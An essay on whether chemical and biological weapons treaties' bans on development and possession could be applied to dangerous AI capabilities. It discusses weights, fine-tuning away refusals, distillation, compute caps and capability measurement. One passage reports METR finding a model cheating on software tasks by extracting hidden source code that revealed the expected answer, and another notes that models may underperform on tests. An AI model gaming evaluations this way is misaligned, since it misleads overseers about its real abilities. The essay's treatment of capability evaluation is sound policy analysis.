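# Whether bans on developing and possessing weapons can be applied to AI capabilities

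## What does a possession ban add to a ban on use?

Arms-control treaties restrict weapons in two main ways. Under a use ban, states promise not to use a weapon in war but may still make and store it. A possession ban prohibits them from holding the weapon at all, and in practice such treaties also prohibit developing or producing it. States banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925, then banned possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons in 1993. Whether they could do the same for an artificial intelligence (AI) capability, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, depends partly on what AI systems are like and partly on what a possession ban achieves.

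### Three treaties

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans its parties from using poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war, but it does not mention developing, producing or storing them. It also binds the parties only "as between themselves". According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), this means that a state attacked with gas may respond with gas, and that the Protocol does not protect an enemy that never joined. Many governments wrote much the same into reservations when they ratified. For most of its history, the Protocol, which had 146 parties in April 2025, was therefore in effect a ban on first use between its parties.

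The negotiators had reasons for banning only use. In 1920 the military officers who advised the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, held that limits on peacetime production would not restrain anyone in wartime and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that its composition would make its manufacture harder to stop than that of guns. When the United States proposed in 1925 to ban the export of war gases, delegates objected that countries without a chemical industry would have no way to respond to countries that had one. The conference had a mandate to regulate the arms trade but not to impose disarmament, and because many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, its delegates had no good way to tell an industrial chemical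 from a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. It has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. The treaty has no inspection body. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold a veto.

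The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, similarly bans chemical weapons and adds inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites and chemical plants, and have watched states destroy their stocks. A party can also request a challenge inspection of another party. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes these inspections as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal for the inspected party.

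Both conventions judge a material by its purpose, which addresses the problem the delegates of 1925 could not solve. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, in a type and quantity that fits the work, but the same culture counts as a weapon if it has no such justification.

### What changes when states may not hold the weapon

Comparing the 1925 Protocol with the later treaties slightly overstates what a possession ban adds. Part of the improvement came from the words "never under any circumstances", which removed the right to retaliate, and negotiators could write those words into a use ban too. Most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn the reservations that preserved that right. It is fairer to compare a possession ban with an unconditional use ban.

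Even a government that has unconditionally promised not to use a weapon can keep it and use it in a crisis. In February 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov declared that his country still adhered to the Geneva Protocol but that, if its enemies used gas or bacteria, it was "fully prepared" to use them too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, recounts that the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion. Voroshilov had broken no rule, but his superiors objected because he had revealed that the Soviet Union possessed such weapons, while its propaganda held that only capitalist states did. Such stocks also give every rival a reason to keep its own. If all sides honour a possession ban, no state has a stock to use in a panic or needs one to retaliate.

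A possession ban also delays a state that has disarmed and then decides to cheat. The state must first rebuild its supply of agent, its plants, its munitions and its trained staff, which gives other governments time to notice, protest or prepare defences. The length of this delay depends on what the ban leaves in place. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) describes at least seven or eight Soviet plants that were ready to start producing biological agents, on a scale of thousands of tons, within a year of an order. Documents from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, show that from November 1986 its members discussed destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme. If they had done so, the Soviet Union would have held no biological weapons but would still have been perhaps a year away from mass production. A ban on possessing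 finished weapons therefore achieves little unless it also covers development and production.

A possession ban also allows violations to be detected earlier. Under a use ban, the first violation is an attack. In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, the Geneva Protocol gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis to investigate alleged chemical attacks, but investigators could begin only after the alleged harm. Under a possession ban, a stockpile or a weapons test is already a violation, so whoever finds it can raise the alarm before the weapon is used in an attack.

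Weapons can also kill by accident, which a ban on use does not cover. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, and by Zilinskas's account the resulting outbreak killed several people.

A possession ban can leave an honest state worse off than a use ban that lets both sides stay armed, because a state that has given up its stock cannot reply in kind if a rival secretly keeps weapons. The smaller states at the 1925 conference had a similar worry about their neighbours' chemical industries. Much of a possession ban's value therefore depends on whether the parties can check on each other, which they could not do under the biological treaty.

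### The Soviet programme

Britain had already given up its biological weapons when it proposed a treaty on them, and the United States renounced its offensive programme in November 1969. According to Leitenberg, the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Soviet and American negotiators deleted both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union violated the Convention from the day it entered into force.

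The existing programme had been stagnating. Zilinskas credits its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the leadership, who argued that genetic engineering could produce pathogens better suited to war than any found in nature. Several scientists who had known him said in interviews that he had little interest in weapons. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West, and a military programme was the surest way to get money for it. The treaty thus had to constrain a young science with both civilian and military uses, and people who had their own reasons to develop it.

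By Leitenberg's count, the programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus the island test site. Some of the facilities were under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. By 1990 the programme had proof-tested 13 agents. *Biological Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, with between 25,000 and 32,000 employees at the peak. The two counts may differ because they use different definitions of a "facility". Both are reconstructions from defectors, interviews with former Biopreparat staff and some Politburo papers, and the military's own records remain closed.

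No procedure in the treaty uncovered any of this. It came to light in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Convention entered into force, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested in March 1990, then pressed Soviet leaders up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological facilities, but the negotiations that followed ended in 1996 without result, and in 2014 Leitenberg wrote that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The matter remains unsettled. According to a US government compliance report quoted by the Washington Times (2025), Russia's offensive programme "continued and evolved" from the Soviet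 one.

Without inspections, a state that complies with a ban also has no good way to prove it. After Nixon's announcement in 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The scheme ended by mid-1971, and Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that it did not influence the Soviet decision. But a Soviet official who believed the claim would have had no inspection report to contradict it.

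The biological ban did help. Once the defector had talked, it gave Washington and London a legal basis for demanding that the programme close, before anyone had used a Soviet biological weapon. Under the Geneva Protocol alone, the Soviet Union could have run all of those plants openly. But the ban did not provide the early warning, which depended on one scientist's decision to leave.

### What there is to hold in the case of AI

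It is less clear what "holding" means for AI than for a weapon. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that the American company Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta documented it unusually well, although stronger models have long since overtaken it.

Meta trained the model with a computer program that went through about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, predicting each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusted a large set of numbers to improve later predictions. Meta used up to 16,000 specialised chips, and the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

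A model's weights are the numbers left at the end of training, and they determine what the model does. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and nobody can work out everything the model is able to do by reading the file.

Running the finished model is called inference. A user types a question, and the computer passes it through the weights to produce an answer one token at a time. This takes far less computing power than training. A single server with several of the same chips can run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B. A capability is what a model can do when run this way with particular tools, a given amount of computing power and a user of a given skill. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on who runs them and with what resources.

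Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. Meta fine-tuned the original model on examples of good answers so that it would follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune them again, for example to adapt the model for medical use or to remove the refusals.

That possibility matters because Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its weights for download. Many other developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Meta can stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies that others have already made.

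### Why AI is a hard case

Weights are easy to copy. Once inspectors have watched a state destroy a chemical shell, that shell is gone, but someone who deletes a file of weights may still have another copy. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons for the Hoover Institution, writing that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and supervise their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. Copying also removes most of the delay that a possession ban is supposed to create, because a state that kept one hidden copy would need only a suitable server and perhaps an afternoon to get it running.

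Even a state that had deleted every copy of a model could train a new one, because the methods are public. Meta, for example, published a long technical paper on how it built Llama 3.1. A state that cheated would still need data, engineers and chips. The chips needed for the largest models are expensive and hard to hide, so deletion would delay a state that wanted to rebuild one. The delay would come mainly from the need for equipment and money, and little of it from the need for secret know-how, which slows some weapons programmes.

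The remaining difficulty is that dangerous abilities arise in general models. Meta did not set out to build a chemistry assistant, but a model trained on enough text picks up chemistry along with law, cookery and programming, and the knowledge that helps a student with an exam overlaps with what would help a poisoner. Trabucco treats this as a break with the past, since chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned", but chemistry already had a dual-use problem in 1925. The general-purpose criterion eased that problem largely because the type and quantity of a chemical are evidence of its purpose. An inspector who finds tonnes of nerve agent does not need other proof of intent. Quantity provides no such evidence for a model, because a single copy can serve both the student and the poisoner.

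## What would each act banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention mean for AI?

*Article I General Obligations*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the convention's central bans. Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone. It may not use them, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. It must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons plants it has.

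These duties fall on governments, while private companies build most of the strongest AI models, but an AI treaty could handle this as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that each party must pass laws extending the bans to individuals and companies. The banned acts are harder to apply to AI. The table lists each act with an assessment of whether the same verb, applied to AI, would cover similar conduct.

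| Duty in Article I | For a nerve agent | Nearest AI act | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to develop | Finding an agent, a way to make it and a munition to carry it | Training or fine-tuning a model to have the ability | Good for deliberate work, absent for abilities that arise unintended |
| Not to produce | Making each batch from precursors | The training run, or copying the file | Partial: only the first copy takes real effort |
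| Not to otherwise acquire | Buying, seizing or stealing agent | Downloading, buying or stealing weights; distillation | Good for weights, partial for distillation |
| Not to stockpile | Storing tonnes for a war | Keeping many copies, or the chips to run them | Absent for copies, partial for chips |
| Not to retain | Keeping old shells | Keeping any copy, including backups | Good in wording, hard to check |
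| Not to transfer | Shipping agent to someone else | Sending or publishing weights; perhaps hosted access | Good for weights, partial for access, doubtful for published methods |
| Not to use | Releasing the agent | Running the model to cause the harm | Partial: a person must often act on the output |
| Not to prepare militarily | Planning, organising units, training troops | Building a harness, planning attacks around the model, rehearsing | Good |
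| Not to assist or induce | Giving a weapons programme precursors or know-how | Giving it hosted access, fine-tuning, chips or advice | Good in wording, very wide in effect |
| To destroy weapons | Burning or neutralising agent | Deleting every copy | Partial: a hidden copy restores everything |
| To destroy weapons plants | Demolishing the final-stage plant | Dismantling the data centre that trained the model | Absent: the same chips do ordinary work |

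### Developing an ability that nobody sought

Chemists who develop a nerve agent do so knowingly, choosing a family of compounds, testing how toxic each one is and working out how to deliver it. The treaty's reporting rules are also written for deliberate work. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, parties must declare establishments that they have used "primarily" for developing chemical weapons since 1946. A company that trains a general language model does not run an establishment of that kind, even if the model turns out to contain information about chemical weapons.

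An AI developer chooses the training data, model size and computing power, but does not directly choose the model's abilities. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 only to predict text, yet found in 2020 that it could add two-digit numbers almost without error. The same process can produce a model that can troubleshoot a chemical synthesis, and the developer will learn of this only if someone tests for it. Tests can also miss the ability. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, sometimes succeeds months after release, when somebody finds a better prompt or connects a useful tool. It is then unclear when anyone "developed" the ability.

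Drug discovery is an intermediate case. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by experts advising the treaty's inspectorate, describes an experiment by Urbina and colleagues (2022). They changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. Someone would still have to make the molecules, but a tool that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it can also help them look for it. The ordinary meaning of "develop" suggests that Urbina's group developed the dangerous ability when they changed the settings, rather than the company when it built the model. But most of the work went into the original model, so a ban that covered only the change of settings would leave nearly all of the capability legal.

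A treaty could ban training that aims at a dangerous ability. Developers could obey this rule, and it would cover a deliberate weapons programme but not general models. A ban on any training that results in such an ability would also cover general models, but developers could not tell beforehand whether a training run was legal.

A compromise would require developers to remove the ability or delete the model once they discovered it. This seems workable, though it would in effect ban retention. It would also reward developers who avoid looking for the ability, so the treaty would need to require testing. OPCW's experts list such tests, run before release, among the possible safeguards for AI chemistry tools, an idea they take from work by Pannu and colleagues (2025) on biological models. A separate problem is whether anyone can measure a capability well enough for a treaty to rely on the result.

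Chemical plants sometimes make banned substances unintentionally too. Under Article II, a plant does not count as a weapons facility if the substance is an unavoidable by-product, makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product, and comes from a plant open to declaration and inspection. An AI treaty could likewise tolerate by-products and monitor their source, but it could not borrow the percentage limit. Nobody knows how to calculate what share of a model consists of weapons expertise, and a very small share might be all that a poisoner needs.

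### Producing, storing and acquiring

Producing a nerve agent is a different activity from inventing it. Every kilogram uses up precursors and plant time, so a stockpile grows only as fast as the plant can work. For an AI model, the expensive step is the training run, which happens once and both develops the model and produces the first copy. Each further copy takes minutes or hours. A ban on production would therefore have to apply to the training run, which at least requires many chips.

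For AI models, a ban on stockpiling would add almost nothing to a ban on retaining. A hundred chemical shells can do more damage than one, but holding a hundred copies of a model gives no such advantage, because the owner of one copy can make more at any time. Stockpiling chips would be useful, since the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

The treaty's catch-all term "otherwise acquire" covers obtaining a weapon by any means, so it fits the theft, purchase or download of a model's weights. Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is harder to classify, because the person doing it never holds the original weights. They get an approximation of the original model's abilities by asking it what may look like ordinary questions. A ban on the ability itself, unlike a ban on holding particular files, would cover distillation if inspectors could recognise the ability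 in the new model.

The treaty's rule on which state is responsible for a weapon carries over to AI surprisingly well. A party is responsible for weapons that it owns or possesses, and for those in any place under its jurisdiction or control. The negotiators tied jurisdiction and control to places because they could not agree on whether a state "controls" an agent developed by a company it partly owns in another country, a case described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis. The same question arises constantly with AI companies, since a model from one country may run on servers in several others. Under the treaty's rule, each host country would be responsible for the copies on its territory, whoever owned them. But the host would first have to know that the copies were there, which is hard to tell when a model is stored as an encrypted file on a rented server.

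### Transferring and assisting

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* permits some transfers of the most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in the treaty's Schedule 1. They may go only to another country that has joined the treaty, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must normally notify the treaty's inspectorate at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

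Sending someone a file of weights is plainly a transfer, even though the sender keeps the original. Two governments sharing a model for defensive work could follow the convention's conditions for permitted transfers, which include giving notice and preventing retransfer. Open-weight release cannot meet these conditions, because it makes the weights available to everyone at once. There is no known recipient to report and no practical way to stop people from passing the weights on. If a treaty banned possession of a capability, publishing a model that had it would always be a forbidden transfer.

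With hosted access, the weights never leave the developer's servers. OPCW's experts cite a paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on a similar arrangement, the cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments for remote customers. SIPRI thinks such laboratories may transfer intangible technology as well as materials. By that reasoning, an answer containing a synthesis route would transfer technology even though the weights stayed where they were. The treaty's ban on assistance fits hosted access better, because it covers help given "in any way" to anyone, including a company or a private individual. An AI treaty could use "transfer" only for weights and cover hosted access with a separate ban.

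Published methods are harder to count as transfer. A paper on how to train large models is more like a chemistry textbook than a shipment of sarin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. A paper that gave the exact data and settings for adding a banned ability would come closer to assistance, and many cases would fall in between. A broad reading of "assist" could also cover the chipmaker, the cloud company and perhaps the electricity supplier, because Article I does not specify what a helper must know. This problem is milder for chemical suppliers because the treaty's schedules list chemicals that they should be careful with.

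### Preparing, using and destroying

The ban on military preparations carries over to AI with little change. Preparation may include planning, organisation and training, and according to the American analysis, the negotiators added the ban to make a secret or sudden chemical capability harder to build. A general model likewise becomes useful to an army only after people build a harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), connect the model to military data and rehearse with it. This work is deliberate and leaves records such as budgets and orders. Because a capability depends partly on tools and user skill, a state that obeyed the ban would also have a less capable system.

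The ban covers only military preparations, so separate laws would be needed for criminals. A team that tests its own country's networks does much the same work as a team preparing to attack another country's. Defensive and offensive work on chemical weapons overlap in a similar way, and the chemical treaty expressly allows research into protection and the production of protective equipment. An AI treaty would also need to allow defensive work, and it would be just as hard to tell defenders from attackers.

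"Use" of a nerve agent means releasing it. An AI model often contributes earlier, by giving advice that a person then acts on. Someone who makes a pathogen with a model's help has violated the existing ban on biological weapons, and the model's role resembles an adviser's. In a cyberattack, however, the model's own actions may do the damage, in which case "use" applies directly.

Article I also bans the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Parties may still keep them for policing but must declare which ones they hold. The negotiators accepted this narrower ban for substances that police forces everywhere had and meant to keep. General AI models have far more lawful users than tear gas, so this ban may be a more realistic precedent for them than the rule on nerve agents.

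The duty to demolish weapons plants is the hardest to apply to AI. It covers equipment that a state has designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a banned agent or for filling weapons with it. A plant remains covered even if it no longer makes weapons, although the parties can let a state convert it instead in exceptional cases. A literal AI version of this rule would require a state to demolish any data centre that had once trained a banned model, even though the same chips could be training a translation model the next day. In a nerve-agent plant, inspectors can identify the equipment used for the final stage, and the state can demolish it without losing the rest of the site. AI training has no separate equipment for a final stage, because the same chips are used throughout.

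### A weapon defined by its purpose

Article II defines what Article I bans, using the general-purpose criterion. Inspectors use the treaty's schedules to decide where to look, but a chemical can be a weapon without being listed. According to the American analysis, the definition was meant to cover known, unknown and future chemicals. A similarly open definition would be valuable for AI, since new models appear much faster than governments can amend a treaty.

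The Indian National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention describes the definition of a chemical weapon as a test of intent, with an objective element to guard against abuse of that test. The objective element covers the type of chemical as well as the quantity. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the American analysis notes that it would not justify nerve gas for capturing escaped prisoners.

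The Convention's type criterion could carry over to some narrow AI models. A company would have difficulty explaining why a model meant to answer billing questions is good at designing toxins. But if the company had fine-tuned a general model it bought, it could easily explain that the general model already had that ability.

Quantity is no help with weights, and counting copies would mostly reveal how careful someone is about backups.

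Article II also treats equipment differently from chemicals. Munitions count as chemical weapons only if they are "specifically designed" to cause harm with toxic chemicals, and other equipment counts only if it serves such munitions "directly", which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis interprets as "solely". Artillery and aircraft that could deliver chemical weapons therefore stay outside the ban. If a treaty treated general models like toxic chemicals, every strong model would be illegal until its holder justified it. If it treated them like aircraft, a model would be illegal only if someone had built it to cause harm, which would exempt almost all strong models.

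### Could computing power stand in for quantity?

Model weights have no useful quantity to limit, but running a model takes chips, electricity and time, which inspectors can in principle measure. A treaty might therefore limit the compute used to run models, as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits quantities of certain chemicals.

A party to the Convention may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must make them mainly at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything. These limits work because lawful uses need only tiny amounts of nerve agent while military use needs large amounts, so a large stock has no innocent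 explanation.

With AI, the lawful demand is often the larger one. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it produces. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed technical answer of 10,000 tokens would then take

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁴ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Training the model took nearly five billion times as much. Suppose a poisoner asks for a hundred such answers, totaling a million tokens. A modest commercial service with a million customers, each receiving ten answers of 500 tokens a day, produces five billion tokens daily. That is 5,000 times the poisoner's total, so a cap low enough to stop the poisoner would also force the service to close.

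Chlorine is a better chemical comparison here than sarin. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and waterworks now use it in bulk, so a large stock is little evidence that someone intends to make weapons. The quantity test is also weaker against small groups than against armies, even for nerve agents. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists lone individuals and domestic settings among the ways chemical weapons could re-emerge, and a person planning a murder needs far less than a tonne. Much of the concern about AI involves people like this, and counting quantities was never the main protection against them.

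Inference compute is more informative about abilities that require running a model for a long time or running many copies at once, such as searching through enormous numbers of molecules or attacking thousands of networks simultaneously. A cap would limit the scale of such operations, but metering compute can't distinguish attack from defence or bookkeeping. The cap would also become less effective over time as people found ways to get the same result with less compute, whereas a gram of sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1993.

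### The right to hold a dangerous capability

*Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each party the right to develop, produce, acquire, retain, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. The treaty bans these same acts for chemical weapons. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel. The parties must also avoid hampering economic or technological development when they apply the treaty's controls.

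For AI, the peaceful purposes would cover almost everything people now do with general models. The protective purposes would include testing models for dangerous abilities, building filters against misuse, and finding software flaws before attackers do. Some of this work requires what the treaty would ban. For example, a tester who wants to measure a model's full abilities needs a version that does not refuse.

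A ban on possessing dangerous AI capabilities may soon have to exempt the OPCW, which enforces the chemical treaty. In March 2026 its experts recommended that the inspectorate explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals closest to known warfare agents and for finding new ways to make those agents, particularly from chemicals that the treaty does not list. The purpose is sensible, since inspectors would learn what their present checks miss. But a model that finds unmonitored routes to nerve agents is a very clear case of the dangerous capabilities that such a ban would cover.

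Exemptions for chemicals are fairly safe because the permitted quantities are small. A state that diverted its whole permitted stock of nerve agent would have at most a tonne, which could kill a great many people but would not supply an army for long. But a single copy of an AI model at an approved laboratory contains the whole capability, so a thief, or a government that changed its mind about complying, would get all of it.

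Negotiators could still copy the other conditions: one approved site in each country, declared projects, isolated computers and regular inspections. A limit on computing power would make more sense at these sites than worldwide. The chips would be in one known place and staff would have declared how much computing each experiment needed, so inspectors could ask about any use beyond that. The limit would no longer apply to an AI model once someone took a copy off the site.

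## Can a dangerous AI capability be defined well enough to ban holding it?

A possession ban needs a way to tell whether somebody holds the banned thing. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample without knowing who owns it or what equipment they have. An inspector who has the complete weights of an AI model may still not know whether its owner has a given capability, because that also depends on the software built around the model, the computing power used for each answer and the user's skill.

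Researchers have tried to define capabilities formally. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities from one model to another, counts a capability as present in a model M when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ.

Here q is a question drawn from some chosen set, p is a way of prompting the model, m is the score, E is the average over questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average must also stay clearly above the baseline when someone slightly rewords the questions or prompts. This definition is precise, but a treaty would have to specify the questions, the prompts, the scoring rule and the pass mark. The formula also has no separate terms for the harness, the computing power or the user, all of which can greatly change the result.

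### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which carries forward only the model's own notes. It scored 99.9 per cent on a harness that also kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. If a treaty banned any model that scored above 80 per cent, whether Astra was legal would depend on the harness, even though the weights were the same.

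Computing power also affects the score, but not consistently. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting for reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. Yet the maximum-effort run cost less than the low-effort run (about $26,000 against about $38,000), and the model scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at the low setting. On the other harness, the effort setting made little difference, with every score between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. A treaty therefore could not correct for computing power and harness separately, because the effect of one depends on the other.

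About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show a similar pattern.

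ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with its developer's own tools, so neither gives the "true" score. For a ban, the relevant score would presumably be the one a model gets with the best harness a violator could build, and nobody can test that in advance.

The scoring rule can matter more than the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

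When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it left out the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The most relevant figure depends on the ability being measured. Cheating on an ordinary programming task is a failure to do the job, but some of the same cheating would demonstrate skill at breaking into computers. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could get different results from the same tasks.

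METR still used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Experts can make a useful judgement without a reliable score, but a government accused of breaking a treaty could easily dispute that judgement.

### Measuring the person instead of the model

People worry about AI in biology largely because a model might help an untrained person make a pathogen, so an obvious test is to give untrained people a model and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet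 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

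Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, although chance could explain the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

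The benefit was small even though the team had chosen the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks. This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, but the participants may also not have used them well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial therefore measured how well particular people did with particular models, not how much biological knowledge the models contained. An experienced virologist might have gained more from the same models, or might not have needed them.

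The result is only weakly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Models have improved since mid-2025, and people have had more practice with them. The team warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

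A treaty body that relied on such trials would also always be late. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) complains in an explanation of its safety policy that more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory study is complete.

### What a failed test leaves open

A test in which a model produces a working attack on a piece of software shows that the model can do so with that harness, but a failed test shows only that the model failed under those conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent abilities, which better prompts or similar methods can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training. A failed test does not show whether the ability is latent or absent.

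Models may underperform on tests, and a single failure may be an accident. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) advises against inferring a missing ability from one failed question, because the model's output varies randomly, the wording may be ambiguous, and the software may misread the answer. Asking more questions helps with these problems, but not with poor methods used throughout the testing. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

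A success can also mislead, but a tester can usually check it with another test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that it could not have memorised, because nobody had reported them. No similar follow-up could show that a model lacks an ability, because there is always another prompt, tool or user to try.

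### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies have already had to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the lower one covers known kinds of weapon. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches that lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.

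CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. It applies if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do work, from designing an agent to deploying it, for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023.

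Both definitions describe the user as carefully as the model, which is sensible given the results of Hong and colleagues. But this means no one can tell whether a model meets them by examining the model alone. The comparison with 2023 requires an assessor to estimate what a hypothetical team could have done with older tools.

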